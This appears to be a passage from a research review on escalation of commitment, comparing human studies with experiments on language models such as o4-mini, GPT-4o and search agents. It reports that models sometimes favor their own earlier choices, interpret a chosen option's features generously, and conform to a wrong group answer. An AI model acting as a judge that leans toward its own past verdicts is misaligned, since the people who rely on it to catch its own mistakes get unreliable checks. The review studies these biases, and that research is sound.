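In *Performance Evaluation in a Dynamic Context*, Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) applied Staw's idea to appraisals. They gave 298 business majors two years of disappointing performance data on a recently promoted employee. Participants who had made the promotion decision rated the employee more favorably than those whose predecessor had made it. Schultze and colleagues note that the experiment didn't test whether the more favorable ratings led to any further decision, such as keeping the employee in the job.

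*Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* describes a laboratory experiment in which managers evaluated employees they had hired, employees they had turned down but received anyway, and employees the experimenters had assigned without consulting them. In all four versions of the experiment, managers were biased in favor of people they had hired or against people they had turned down. An earlier rejection may therefore commit a person to their verdict just as an approval does. This matters for resubmitted work, where the earlier verdict is always a rejection.

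Schoorman (1988) studied supervisors who had helped hire the employees they appraised. According to Schultze and colleagues, the result was the same as in the 1982 experiment: raters gave poor performance higher ratings when they had selected the employee.

Outside the laboratory, though, nobody assigns supervisors to hiring decisions at random. Higher ratings from a supervisor who took part could be accurate, because the supervisor may have picked someone they work well with or may know about strengths that don't appear in the figures. The laboratory version rules this out by giving everyone the same data on the same imaginary employee, but its raters have no career at stake and will never meet the employee.

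### New managers and new inspectors

If people are slow to admit that their own decisions have failed, an organization should recognize more failures after the people in charge leave. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, tested this with nine years of data from 132 California banks. After senior managers left, banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. Neither loss provisions nor write-offs predicted which managers would leave, which counts against the idea that banks with bad loans were firing the people responsible.

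It doesn't fully settle the matter, because the departures and the write-offs could have a common cause. A board may realize that a bank is in trouble before the accounts show it, replace the managers, and tell the new ones to clean up.

Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, avoided this problem by studying banks owned by the Indian government, whose chief executives must retire at 60 however well the bank is doing. For each of 79 retirements, they compared the bank with similar banks that kept their chief that quarter. Loss provisions as a share of income rose by 8.5% in the new chief's first quarter, but had not changed in the old chief's last quarter. In these banks, then, the change of chief caused a change in how the bank judged its existing loans.

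Why it did so is less clear. Sarkar and colleagues consider three explanations:

- New chiefs exaggerate the losses at the start so that later profits look better. But the extra provisions mostly anticipated loans that did go bad later, so they were not just an accounting trick.
- New chiefs reveal problems that their predecessors had hidden. This is the closest of the three to escalation. But the banks' share prices fell by 1.7% around the new chief's first results, whereas earlier studies had found that investors welcome honest accounts of losses.
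- New chiefs protect themselves. They don't yet know what is in the loan book, and they don't want the blame for someone else's mistakes.

Sarkar and colleagues favor self-protection as the explanation. Lending also fell by 7% in the year of the change, but not because new chiefs cut off borrowers whose failing loans the old chief had kept alive with new credit. State-owned companies outside banking, where new chiefs can more easily find out what they have inherited, showed no comparable changes.

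The share-price evidence seems to me the weakest part of the case, because investors have good reason to sell when they learn that a bank has more bad loans than they thought, regardless of who tells them or why. Still, the study weakens the 1997 result as evidence for commitment, because a new manager may have incentives to judge old loans harshly even if the predecessor judged them fairly.

In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) studied restaurant inspections in Florida, where sometimes the same inspector returns and sometimes a new one comes. After accounting for differences in how strict inspectors are, they found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit.

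Jin and Lee attribute the gap between new and returning inspectors to two causes. Restaurants learn what a particular inspector cares about and fix those things, and inspectors pay more attention on their first visit than on later ones. Both explanations make a new inspector useful. Inspectors might well also be reluctant to find faults they had missed in a kitchen they passed, but neither explanation depends on that.

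### Why people stand by earlier choices

Staw's explanation was *self-justification*. People like to think of themselves as competent, and a failed decision threatens that view, so they try to prove the decision right, even when no one else is watching. *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman, 1984) examined whether the discomfort of having been wrong drives escalation, using 183 people who decided alone or in groups. This is hard to establish because someone who sincerely thinks the division will recover would give many of the same answers as someone who needs it to recover.

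In this design, researchers assign people at random to make the first choice or inherit it, but everyone who makes the choice gets the division they prefer, while only some of those who inherit it do. Suppose that people invest €11 million in a division they like and €6 million in one they don't. Those who chose the division will average €11 million, and those who inherited it will average €8.5 million if half of them like it. That gap of €2.5 million is about the size that Schultze and colleagues found, and it arises without anyone trying to justify an earlier choice.

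*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports two experiments in which people who had inherited a choice they agreed with invested about as much, and persisted about as long, as people who had made the choice themselves. Once the researchers accounted for preferences, responsibility for the choice had no further effect.

This is the strongest challenge to self-justification, and it resembles the earlier case of a model that gives the upload feature 3.9 in two separate fresh contexts. But choosing something may make people like it more. If so, responsibility produces part of the preference, and comparing people with equal preferences would hide the effect the comparison was meant to find.

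A separate motive is to save face before others, and sticking with a decision can help people do that. In experiments with 3,888 people, reported in *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) found that decision makers who stick with a losing course earn more trust. Umphres (2020) found that observers also rate them as more competent, warmer and more confident, but only when they had already invested something. Otherwise, observers preferred the person who declined to go ahead.

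These experiments show that persistence brings social rewards, but not that people persist to get them. If they did, having an audience should make them escalate more. In their second experiment, Schultze and colleagues told the participants who had made the first choice that a conference presentation would include their photograph and a description of their decisions. The gap between the groups was €1.44 million, smaller than in the two later experiments, where participants weren't told this (€2.82 million and €2.31 million). The experiments also differed in other ways, so this doesn't rule out an effect of publicity, but it gives no sign of a large one.

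Psychologists have also tested whether escalation depends on what people expect to answer for. In an early experiment, people who expected to answer for the outcome of their decision escalated more, and people who expected to explain how they made the decision escalated less. Another team later repeated the experiment as closely as possible, then tried again with stronger instructions and a larger sample. They found neither effect in either attempt.

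*Sunk cost* is the money, time or effort already spent on a project, which ought not to matter because no decision can recover it. A review of more than 160 studies found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more. Sunk cost can't by itself explain the gap between the two groups in Staw's design, since both see the same past spending, but it could explain why both put so much into a failing division. In the last three experiments by Schultze and colleagues, even those who had inherited the choice gave it around two fifths of the available money. Approving a document usually takes a reviewer little time or effort, so I expect sunk cost to matter less when people reconsider a document than a factory.

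A variant of this idea is that people take more risks when they see themselves as losing. The person who made the investment would see the bad results as a loss to win back, while the successor would see them as a new starting point. This predicts the same gap as self-justification, so Staw's design can't distinguish the two explanations.

The evidence favors honest belief as the main cause, at least in the laboratory. People chose the division because they thought it was better, they still think so after one set of bad results, and they read new reports in that light. This can still lead to bad decisions, but the remedy would be different. Removing the threat of blame won't make someone drop a project they sincerely believe in. They need better evidence, or a colleague who doesn't share the belief. Replacing them with someone who agrees with them would achieve little.

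### Effects of order alone

The order in which people judge cases also affects their verdicts, even when they have no commitment to an earlier verdict. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires followed one decision with the opposite one more often than the merits of the cases could explain. A judge who had just granted asylum was a little less likely to grant it to the next applicant. The researchers think the most likely cause is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of the same outcome is due to end, though they can't rule out that people were judging each case by contrast with the one before. Li and Ding's language-model judges showed a similar pattern, becoming slightly less likely to accept a proposal after accepting one.

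Contrast is clearer in work on search engines. Scholer and colleagues (2013) found that people who began with irrelevant documents gave higher relevance scores than people who began with relevant ones, including for documents that both groups read afterward. Later researchers looked for this effect, called threshold priming, in language models.

Neither result conflicts with escalation of commitment, because both concern how people judge the next case, not how they reassess an earlier one. A loan officer who has just approved one applicant might be stricter with the next, and a year later be too patient when the first misses payments. An experiment that mixes the two situations could show no effect.

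A third effect of order is a steady rise in ratings. *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes O'Connor and Cheema's analysis of 5,511 scores from three judges over 20 seasons of the television show *Dancing With the Stars*. Average scores rose from season to season, and better dancing didn't explain the rise. In 991 university course sections, instructors gave higher grades the more often they had taught a course. The average grade rose from a B+ to an A− over about 20 offerings, or roughly 0.02 grade points each time.

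In a laboratory version, 168 students rated ten short stories in random order, one a day. They tended to rate each story higher than the last. They noticed that rating was getting easier, but they didn't think they were becoming more generous. O'Connor and Cheema conclude that people mistake the ease of the task for the quality of the work. Shuffling the items doesn't prevent this, because the effect depends on the rater's experience. O'Connor suggests giving raters an explicit standard.

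In workplace studies, this upward drift could be mistaken for commitment. A supervisor who hired an employee has often been appraising that person for longer than a supervisor who inherited the employee, and might be more lenient for that reason alone. A new supervisor might be severe partly from lack of practice, and not only because they are free of a predecessor's commitments. Laboratory studies of escalation largely avoid this problem because all the participants are new to the task.

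### The marks of human commitment

Researchers commonly attribute four features to human commitment, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Mark | Support |
|---|---|
| It depends on responsibility for the earlier decision | Moderate. Several experiments find it, but one with 365 people did not, and people's preferences may explain it |
| It appears after bad news | Weak. When Schultze and colleagues compared good and bad news, most of the difference came from people giving less to successful divisions they had chosen |
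| It grows with accountability for the outcome | **Not supported.** Two later experiments failed to reproduce the original finding |
| A new reviewer weakens it | Partial. New bank managers and inspectors do report more problems, but fresh attention and self-protection could also explain this |

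## Experiments that look for human-style commitment in models

Most psychological experiments on commitment consist of a written case and a question, so researchers can give them to a language model almost unchanged. Models have shown human-like commitment in some of these experiments but not in others. They have withdrawn money from failing investments more readily than people do, but their stated opinions shift toward an essay they have just written, as people's do.

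### The failed-investment task

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's investment case to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. In half the runs, the model put $10 million into one of two divisions, saw five years of results, and then split another $20 million between the divisions. In the other half, it inherited the first decision from a predecessor. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment, averaged over 500 runs per cell.

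| Who made the first investment | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65m | $14.41m |
| A predecessor | $5.18m | $14.19m |

The model gave a failing division about a quarter of the money, and slightly less if it had chosen the division itself, which is the opposite of escalation. In the three larger experiments by Schultze and colleagues, people who had chosen the failing division gave it at least half of the same total.

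The $0.53 million gap may not come from responsibility alone. Barkett and colleagues also told the responsible model that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgment, which could have made it more cautious. But the responsible model always got the division it preferred, which should have raised its investment, as it may in human experiments. The prompts also kept the original case's dates, 1967 and 1972, so o4-mini may have recognized a textbook example of a mistake and avoided it.

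In a second study, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment alone and now wanted either to reinvest in the same division or to switch to the other one. The paper reports that the model supported reinvestment after bad results in 0 of 500 runs, but its other figures make it unclear what "support" means. After good results, the rate was 5.6% when the vice president wanted to keep funding the successful division and 85.8% when the vice president wanted to leave it. If these are rates of agreement with the vice president, the model gave bad advice, because it usually favored leaving a successful division. If they are rates of support for the original division, it is hard to see why support was so much lower when the vice president also favored that division. Under either reading, the study can't detect commitment in the model, because the model had no earlier decision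 of its own to defend.

### Group decisions and heavy pressure

In the third study, two agents exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing division. The agents escalated in 46.2% of runs when one was a vice president with sole authority and the other an assistant, and in 99.2% when they were equals. Barkett and colleagues conclude that discussion between peers makes escalation nearly universal.

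This conclusion is doubtful. Every run combined bad results with responsibility for the first investment, so there is no comparison group of agents that inherited the decision. The paper may also have swapped its labels. It states that each condition should have had about 68 escalations if rank made no difference. With 364 escalations in 500 runs, the correct figure is about 182, and 68 is the figure for runs that did *not* escalate. The discussion section also lists this study among those in which the model decided rationally. If the labels are swapped, equals escalated in less than 1% of runs.

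In the fourth study, the model played a vice president who had championed a now-declining division for over twenty years. The character owned stock options tied to the division, feared for their job, was going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and it gave at least 60% in 97.45% of runs.

Barkett and colleagues compare this with an even split, which isn't a baseline. They didn't run the case without the pressures, or with a colleague as the division's champion. The stock options gave the character a financial reason to favor the division, regardless of past decisions. And the model had made no earlier decision, because the prompt supplied the whole history. The result shows that o4-mini can write the decision of a desperate executive, which is useful to know if a developer plans to give a judge an elaborate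 persona. The 2,000 runs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the published quartiles imply that at least half of them gave one of only two answers, 64.61% or 83.60%.

### Sunk costs and unproductive searches

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on short cases about whether to continue a project. Some versions included a sentence about money already spent. In people, such a sentence raises the rate of continuing by about 35 percentage points. The model's rate did not change in nine of twelve conditions and changed by under 2 points in the other three.

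The cases may have been too easy to reveal an effect. They stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective, so a model that always follows such advice would abandon every project with or without the sentence. A judge deciding on a borderline item gets no such hint.

Models also differ in how long they persist with a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a task that psychologists designed to study why people pursue goals they would do better to abandon. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people, GPT-5 persisted more, and other models ranged from very low to very high persistence. Results from o4-mini or gpt-oss-120B therefore may not hold for other models.

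Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested more models and included a direct test of authorship. Their agents searched small collections of documents about invented people and events. One question asked which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials had founded. The answer was four documents away, through the curator's delegation and biography. Another trail led through the organizing committee to the wrong organization.

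Before the agent began, Xiao and Yu put ten search steps along the wrong trail into its history. In comparison runs, the ten steps had the same form and length but went through irrelevant documents. They recorded whether the agent switched to the productive trail within its twelve remaining actions. Eight of the nine models switched less often after the wrong trail, while MiniMax M2.5 showed no drop. The drop was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in seven of the eight. In the other, Qwen3-Next, it was 63.5 points, from 87% of runs after the irrelevant steps to 23.5% after the wrong trail.

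In a separate comparison, the prompt presented a summary of the same steps as either the agent's own work so far or a previous assistant's notes. An agent committed to its own work would switch away more often when the work was someone else's. None of the ten models showed a detectable difference, and Qwen3-Next leaned the other way, switching 8 points less often after the previous assistant's notes.

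A small effect of authorship could have gone unnoticed, because most models switched in the great majority of runs, which left little room for a difference between conditions. Still, the effect of the wrong trail can be explained without commitment. The trail leaves names in the context, such as a committee member's, and an agent that keeps searching for those names will stay on the trail no matter who found them.

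### Agreeing with an essay after writing it

Other research tests *cognitive dissonance*, the theory that people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and change their beliefs to reduce it. In a standard experiment, people write an essay against their own view and then report their attitude, which often moves toward the essay's position. The shift is larger when they believe they chose to write the essay, since people who were ordered to write it can blame the order.

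Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried this with GPT-4o. The model wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or an unrelated essay about the normal distribution. The researchers then told it that a separate task was beginning and asked it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions". It rated Putin on four seven-point questions.

The second study, with 900 runs, either ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay or told it that it could choose freely but that more essays of one kind were needed. The table shows GPT-4o's average rating of Putin, in standard deviations from the overall mean.

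| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the positive and negative essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o was ordered to write them and 2.32 when it appeared to have a choice. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and favorability, to check whether GPT-4o had simply written more persuasive essays when given a choice. Adjusting for these ratings barely changed the result. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional counterpart of the human self, though they describe it as mimicry and not as a sign of consciousness.

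About three quarters of the shift also occurred when the model was given no choice, whereas people usually change little when they are following orders. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may reflect a general tendency for favorable text to produce more favorable text, so their case for a human-like process depends on the remaining quarter.

They also point out that the effects are far larger than those in human studies. This comparison is misleading because human subjects start with different opinions of Putin, while runs of one model vary much less, and lower variation inflates a standardized effect.

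Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reran the first study in three formats for their published reply, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. Sometimes the model wrote the essay and sometimes the user supplied it, but ratings moved toward the essay in every case. They argue that dissonance requires the model to distinguish its own text from the user's, and that the effect can occur without that distinction. They also note that small changes in a prompt's wording can have large and strange effects on a model's output, so a difference in output between "write this" and "choose freely" prompts isn't evidence of a self.

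Lehr and colleagues answered in their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance. They also said that new data refute the critics' evidence.

The critics' experiments explain the shift under orders well, but they don't explain the extra shift when the model has a choice, because the first study, which they repeated, had no condition without a choice. A researcher could test this by combining the two designs, using the "choose freely" wording with essays the user had supplied. If that wording still increased the shift, the wording would be the cause. If it increased the shift only for essays the model wrote, the result would look much more like commitment.

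The basic effect may also depend on how researchers set up the model. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) tested model-based agents in three classic attitude-change experiments, including one in which people do a boring task and then tell someone else it was enjoyable. A minimal agent with no built-in psychological theory did not change its attitude in any condition.

### Better features for the chosen option

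Choice-supportive bias can also affect what a model recalls about its options. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested this in 17 models. Each model chose one option from each of five pairs. The options had features such as comfortable seats or an unexplained rattle, and later in the same conversation the model had to match the features to the options.

Most models matched good features more accurately when those features belonged to the option they had chosen. GPT models also tended to assign bad features to the chosen option, which suggests that they favored it as an answer without necessarily rating it more highly. Smaller models generally showed more bias than larger ones from the same family, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. The models made these mistakes with the feature list still in their context, whereas people make them after partly forgetting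 the list.

A second task did not involve memory. Nineteen models chose between two job candidates, each with three positive, three negative and three neutral traits, and then interpreted the neutral ones. GPT-4o scored the interpretations from −5 (unfavorable) to 5 (favorable). Most models interpreted the chosen candidate's neutral traits favorably or neutrally, and all nineteen interpreted the rejected candidate's unfavorably. The bias grew when the prompt implied that the model controlled the decision, and even adding "to you" to the prompt could change it considerably. Some models were less biased than the 284 university-educated people who took the same test.

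People in the investment experiments similarly rated supportive reports more highly, and a judge that had approved a piece of work might also interpret its ambiguous features generously. But the choice may not have caused the interpretations. The candidates had equal numbers of positive and negative traits, so a model may have chosen the one whose neutral traits it already interpreted more favorably. The paper also describes the evaluator as a second agent that receives the first agent's decision. If so, the bias would come from being told which candidate won, and the evaluator would have no choice of its own to defend. Researchers could help separate these explanations by assigning the winner at random and telling the evaluator either that it had made the choice or that someone else had.

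### Telling a model that it is responsible

Accountability is harder to study in models, because researchers can only describe consequences to a model. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) told models either that they were individually responsible for a check or that they shared the responsibility, and measured how well they detected problems without raising false alarms. On one group of tasks, individual responsibility improved Claude's score by 2.8 to 9.6 points, depending on the wording. GPT-4.1 Mini's score improved clearly only with the most emphatic wording, by 9.3 points. On tasks about documentation, individual responsibility lowered both models' scores by 3.0 to 6.2 points.

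*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) studied how models judge work when their context contains an earlier episode of auditing and repairing work. With reasoning turned on, two Qwen models wrongly flagged sound work about 6% of the time at baseline. This error rate was 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points lower after such an episode than after filler text. Merely telling models about future obligations had a different effect, which depended on the model family.

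Both experiments test how strictly a model checks work. The human studies of accountability examine how people reconsider a verdict they will have to answer for, and neither experiment puts a model in that situation.

### Models and people compared

The table compares these results with the human evidence in the previous section and the earlier experiments on judges.

| Mark of commitment | Models | People | Comparison |
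|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the verdict | Models sometimes favor their own one-letter answers and moral opinions, but not their own search history. o4-mini gave slightly less to a failing division it had chosen. | Several experiments find more investment in one's own failing choice, and at least one finds no escalation. | Partial match for bare opinions; the investment results differ |
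| Reaction to bad news | o4-mini gave a failing division about a third of what it gave a successful one. | In one experiment, people who had made the choice gave more after losses than after good results. | Differ |
| Accountability | Individual responsibility makes checking better or worse, depending on the task. | Two later experiments found no effect on escalation. | Never compared on an earlier verdict |
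| Growth with repetition | Five earlier verdicts have about as much effect as fifty. In searches, Qwen3-Next's switching fell sharply after two steps. | More past spending leads to more escalation. | Never compared on the same task |
| A new reviewer | A fresh context removes the earlier verdict. Agents that receive a record as somebody else's work follow it about as much as their own. | Successors who see the same results often invest less, and new inspectors report more violations. | Match if the new reviewer doesn't see the record; may differ if it does |

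A company that distrusts a manager's view of a project can give the same file to a new manager, who may well be more critical. The last row implies that replacing one model with another may achieve much less if the second model receives the whole conversation, because it reads the same text that influenced the first.

Nobody appears to have tested how a judge reacts to bad news about code it has approved. In a test using the upload feature, the judge would approve the code, learn that the code had exposed customers' files, and then decide whether to keep the feature. Some runs would attribute the approval to the judge and others to a colleague. An investment case is a poor substitute because the right response to a failing division is debatable and models have been trained on a great deal of advice about it.

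### Why similar behavior can have different causes

The usual explanations of human commitment are that people want to protect their self-image or reputation, or that they sincerely hold a belief that outlasts one set of bad results. A model has no career, but a sentence about losing its job can still change what it writes, because the model has learned how people in that position tend to behave. This may have happened in the fourth investment study.

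This imitation also appeared in another of Bose's experiments, in which five other participants all gave the same wrong answer about which line matched another in length. gpt-oss-120B never went along with them when the prompt described a routine task, but it did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch conformity experiment, in which about a third of people's answers follow the group. In some answers, it identified the right line but chose the group's anyway. Llama 3.3 70B, told to be agreeable, conformed in 46.2% of runs of the named experiment but in only 3.8% when Bose replaced the lines with strings of symbols. This suggests that it was reproducing a familiar experiment.

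*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) found that models imitated people's preference for being paid in one currency over another, although a model can spend neither. They did so less often when that meant accepting a worse offer. Models may therefore imitate people most when doing so doesn't worsen their results on the task, as when a judge confirms a borderline verdict that it could defend either way.

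But models don't reproduce every effect described in their training data. Naming the sunk-cost experiment did not produce a sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, and o4-mini did the opposite of what Staw's subjects did. One possible reason is that texts about sunk costs usually include advice to ignore them, so a model learns the advice along with the mistake.

An experimenter can delete a model's earlier verdict but not a person's memory of one. This difference matters a lot when choosing a remedy, but it doesn't explain why the verdict influenced later ones before it was deleted. Human commitment also depends on memory, and a manager who had forgotten hiring someone would presumably not defend the decision.

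For the same reason, Cummins and colleagues' objection that everything a model does depends on its context isn't enough. Psychologists distinguish commitment from anchoring in people, even though everything a person does depends on their brain.

The best argument for the word "commitment" is that a model could give extra weight to its own verdict without pride or fear. The authorship tests by Kumaran and colleagues and by Wang and Koch suggest that models do this, as does the extra shift after an apparently free choice. A learned habit of defending one's own statements could produce all three results. The extra weight would be a problem for a company that relies on a judge to catch the judge's own mistakes, whether or not the judge had any motive.

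The argument against reading these results as human-style commitment is that each could come from the wording of the prompts instead. When Xiao and Yu changed only the stated author of a search history, they detected no effect. The word "commitment" also suggests, without support from the evidence, that bad news will make a model hold more firmly to its earlier decision, or that a new model reading the same record will be free of the old one's bias. A developer who believed the claim about new models might replace the judge but leave the earlier verdict in the new judge's context.
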